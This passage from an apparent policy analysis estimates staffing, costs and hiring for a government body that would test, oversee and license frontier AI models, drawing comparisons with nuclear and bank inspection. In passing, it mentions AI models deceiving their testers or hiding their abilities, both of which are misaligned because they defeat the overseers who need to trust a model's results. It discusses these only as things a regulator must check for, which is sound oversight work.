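
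- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test the models.
- Every frontier company would give evaluators stationed on its premises roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block training, internal use or release, under a defined administrative process.
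- A much stronger model could not help develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.

A regulator with this mandate would make decisions about each of the 20 models before training, before internal use and before release.

| Added task | Cases a year | Person-days each | Person-days a year | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station evaluators at a developer | 5 | 1,200 | 6,000 | Six people, as METR has at Anthropic |
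| Decide on training, internal use or release | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | Assumed |
| Handle appeals and legal work | 1 team | 2,000 | 2,000 | Assumed: ten people |
| Total added | | | 10,400 | |

The three mandates together need 28,270 person-days a year, or 177 positions. At IFP's cost per person, that comes to about $80 million a year, compared with $28 million for the first mandate alone and $51 million for the first two. If fees on the five developers covered all of it, as user fees cover much of drug review, each developer would pay $16 million a year.

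The size of the teams inside the labs is the most uncertain part. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people with access are not necessarily six full-time inspectors, and METR's assessment, still under way at the time, used the equivalent of two and a half.

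#### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They watch daily operations, and specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. Two resident inspectors can be enough because a reactor's design changes little over decades and its licence sets out in detail how to run it. An inspector at an AI developer has no comparable document and would be watching a product that changes every few months.

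Banks are closer to AI developers in this respect. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that first proposed stationing evaluators in labs, compared the proposal with bank supervision, in which supervisors work alongside bank employees. Thomas Curry, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate in 2012 that his agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. That year, traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on positions the examiners had not stopped, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about those positions out of its reports.

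| Size of the team at each developer | People at five developers | Positions for all three mandates |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as at a nuclear site | 10 | 152 |
| 6, as METR has at Anthropic | 30 | 177 |
| 65, as at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | 325 | 545 |

JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 for each of its 65 examiners. By that ratio, a developer with 8,000 employees would get two examiners. Bank teams are large because the banks are large, so an AI developer probably needs closer to six examiners than 65. The case for a larger team is that models do a growing amount of the work inside a lab, so the number of employees understates how much there is to oversee.

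A small team is also less likely to stay independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only access that Anthropic could revoke. METR itself acknowledges the social ties. The point about access is the strongest, and a law would fix that problem. Staffing and social ties would remain problems for a government team, because its best recruits would come from the same small community. The nuclear commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, partly to prevent such ties, but an agency that rotates its staff needs more qualified people.

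METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows that access does not make the findings public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. A government evaluator could act on such evidence without publishing it, whereas METR can only publish its conclusions.

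#### A simpler rule might need fewer evaluators

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the testing, the stationed evaluators and the power to block models. But he expects any government decision to block a model to be a contested judgement call, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle it. His group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

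A cap on research computing would change who the regulator hires. Checking how much computing a company has used for research is closer to auditing accounts than to testing a model, and auditors are easier to find than people who can judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. The regulator might need to do only five audits a year instead of making 60 decisions. It would still need evaluators for the other risks, and officials would have to work out which computing counts as research.

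### How the totals change

Most of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two. Some matter a great deal more than others.

| Positions needed | Testing and advice | Adding checks on companies | Adding licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 62 | 112 | 177 |
| Releases double | 82 | 131 | 211 |
| Developers' models must be tested within 30 days | 80 | 130 | 195 |
| AI does half the work of running tests | 52 | 102 | 167 |
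| Testing takes as many staff per model as at UK AISI | 208 | 257 | 322 |

Doubling the number of releases would raise each staffing total by less than a third because much of the work does not depend on releases. For example, the team that builds tests for cyberattacks is the same size whether it tests 26 models or 52. One more developer would require about 17 more positions at a licensing agency but only three at a testing body.

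The last row matters most. UK AISI's figure includes research that a regulator could skip, so 208 is probably too high for a testing body. The starting figure of 120 person-days could just as easily be too low, since METR used more than that on a single question. The main uncertainty is therefore how thorough a test must be before officials can rely on it, and nobody has set that standard.

#### A 30-day deadline

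*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the final version of its voluntary 30-day testing window with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed a proposal that would make CAISI's test compulsory but let a developer release the model if CAISI ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

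The queueing arithmetic used for licence applications can also give a rough estimate of that capacity. A test that takes 120 person-days needs a team of six to finish in about 21 working days. If 20 models a year are each under review for 30 days, an average of 1.6 are under review at a time. Two teams could cope with that average load, but if models arrived at random, both teams would be busy when about one model in three arrived, and the developer could release that model untested. With four teams, about one model a year would arrive when every team was busy.

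Four teams of six, with cover for leave, require 30 people, about twice as many as the testing takes without a deadline. This adds 18 positions. Developers tend to release models close together because none wants to fall behind a rival for long, so four teams might still be too few in a busy month.

The 24 people who build tests could instead pause that work to help test each model as it arrives. Together with the regular testers, they could cover most busy periods without any new positions. However, an office that kept interrupting them would meet its deadlines but fall behind on new tests, as other overloaded regulators fell behind on their slower duties.

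A licensing agency could avoid some of the pressure by controlling when models are released. If a developer cannot release a model until the regulator has finished testing it, a busy month causes a delay instead of a missed test, and developers will complain. The waiting period in Amodei's proposal would not help directly, because it restricts the use of a new model in AI research, not its release. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period, which is shorter than any of these tests.

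#### Testing with AI

If AI did half the work of running tests, a testing body would need ten fewer positions, or 16% of its staff. A licensing agency would also need ten fewer, but that is only 6% of its staff, because most of them would be based in labs, deciding cases or defending decisions. If AI also halved the work of building tests, the testing body would shrink from 62 positions to 37. Halving the staff time spent running tests would exactly offset a doubling of releases.

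Evaluators already use AI for some of this. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. A regulator that did the same would depend on a company it oversees. When it investigates whether a developer's model hides its abilities, it should not use that model, or a close relative of it, to analyze the evidence. It could use a competitor's model if it has contracts with more than one developer and staff who can check the output.

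### Pay and hiring speed

Even if Congress or the Commission funded all 177 positions, pay limits and slow recruitment would each keep the number of evaluators below 177.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Short tours make a lower salary easier to accept, but they increase the number of people the office has to hire. An office of 177 people who each stay two years would need to recruit nearly 90 people a year to stay the same size. If they stayed four years, it would need about 44. New evaluators who take three months to become useful would spend an eighth of a two-year tour learning the job.

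Paying 20 of the hardest-to-find senior evaluators $400,000 each instead of $195,200 would add $4.1 million a year in salaries, about 5% of the budget for a licensing agency. The obstacle is that federal law caps pay well below $400,000, even for top officials. IFP notes that existing rules let NIST pay senior scientists more than the ordinary scale, but these would close only part of the pay gap with industry.

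IFP also lists ways to bring in people without ordinary hiring. Universities and other agencies can lend staff to CAISI, and agencies can pay it to evaluate models for them. Congress could create a foundation that collects private money for fellowships at NIST. IFP does not expect borrowed staff and paid evaluations to be enough, even for its limited version of the centre.

The EU AI Office's citizenship rule also limits whom it can hire. An expert quoted by Transformer thinks there would be too few qualified Europeans even if the Office had the money to hire them. The Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

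#### Using private evaluators

Amodei's proposal would let the government license outside organisations to do the testing. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such organisations can set their own salaries and choose whom to hire.

Licensing private evaluators would reduce the regulator's staffing needs but increase the total number of people required. Suppose the evaluators ran all the tests, examined the developers in depth and supplied the teams inside the labs, while the regulator repeated a random fifth of the work to check it. The regulator would then need about 117 positions instead of 177, but the total across public and private staff would rise to roughly 190, all from the same small pool of experts.

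The regulator would also have to keep evaluators independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a developer, and METR took no payment for its assessment. But evaluators may not be able to assess five developers every year without payment. The audit reform in Gujarat suggests an alternative, in which developers pay into a common fund and the regulator chooses the evaluator. This would add a little administrative work but stop developers from replacing evaluators they dislike.

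#### How fast an office can grow

When Voss wrote in December 2024, about 30 people at the AI Office worked on the AI Act. The two enforcement units had 71 staff in August 2026. That implies growth of about 25 people a year, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. UK AISI grew from about 150 to about 250 people in the eight months after Voss wrote, a rate of about 150 a year, or six times as fast.

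At 25 a year from August 2026, the EU units would reach the following totals:

| Target | Staff | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Checking companies, starting assumptions | 112 | Spring 2028 |
| Pour Demain's minimum | 160 | Spring 2030 |
| All three mandates, including licensing | 177 | Late 2030 |
| Voss's target for the end of 2025 | 200 | Late 2031 |

If the Commission fills the 40 posts planned for 2027 on time, they would bring the first of these forward. It did not fill its posts on time in its previous hiring drive. A licensing law with 2030 staffing needs would require either a faster way to hire, such as the exemptions the UK gave its institute, or duties that start in stages as staff arrive.
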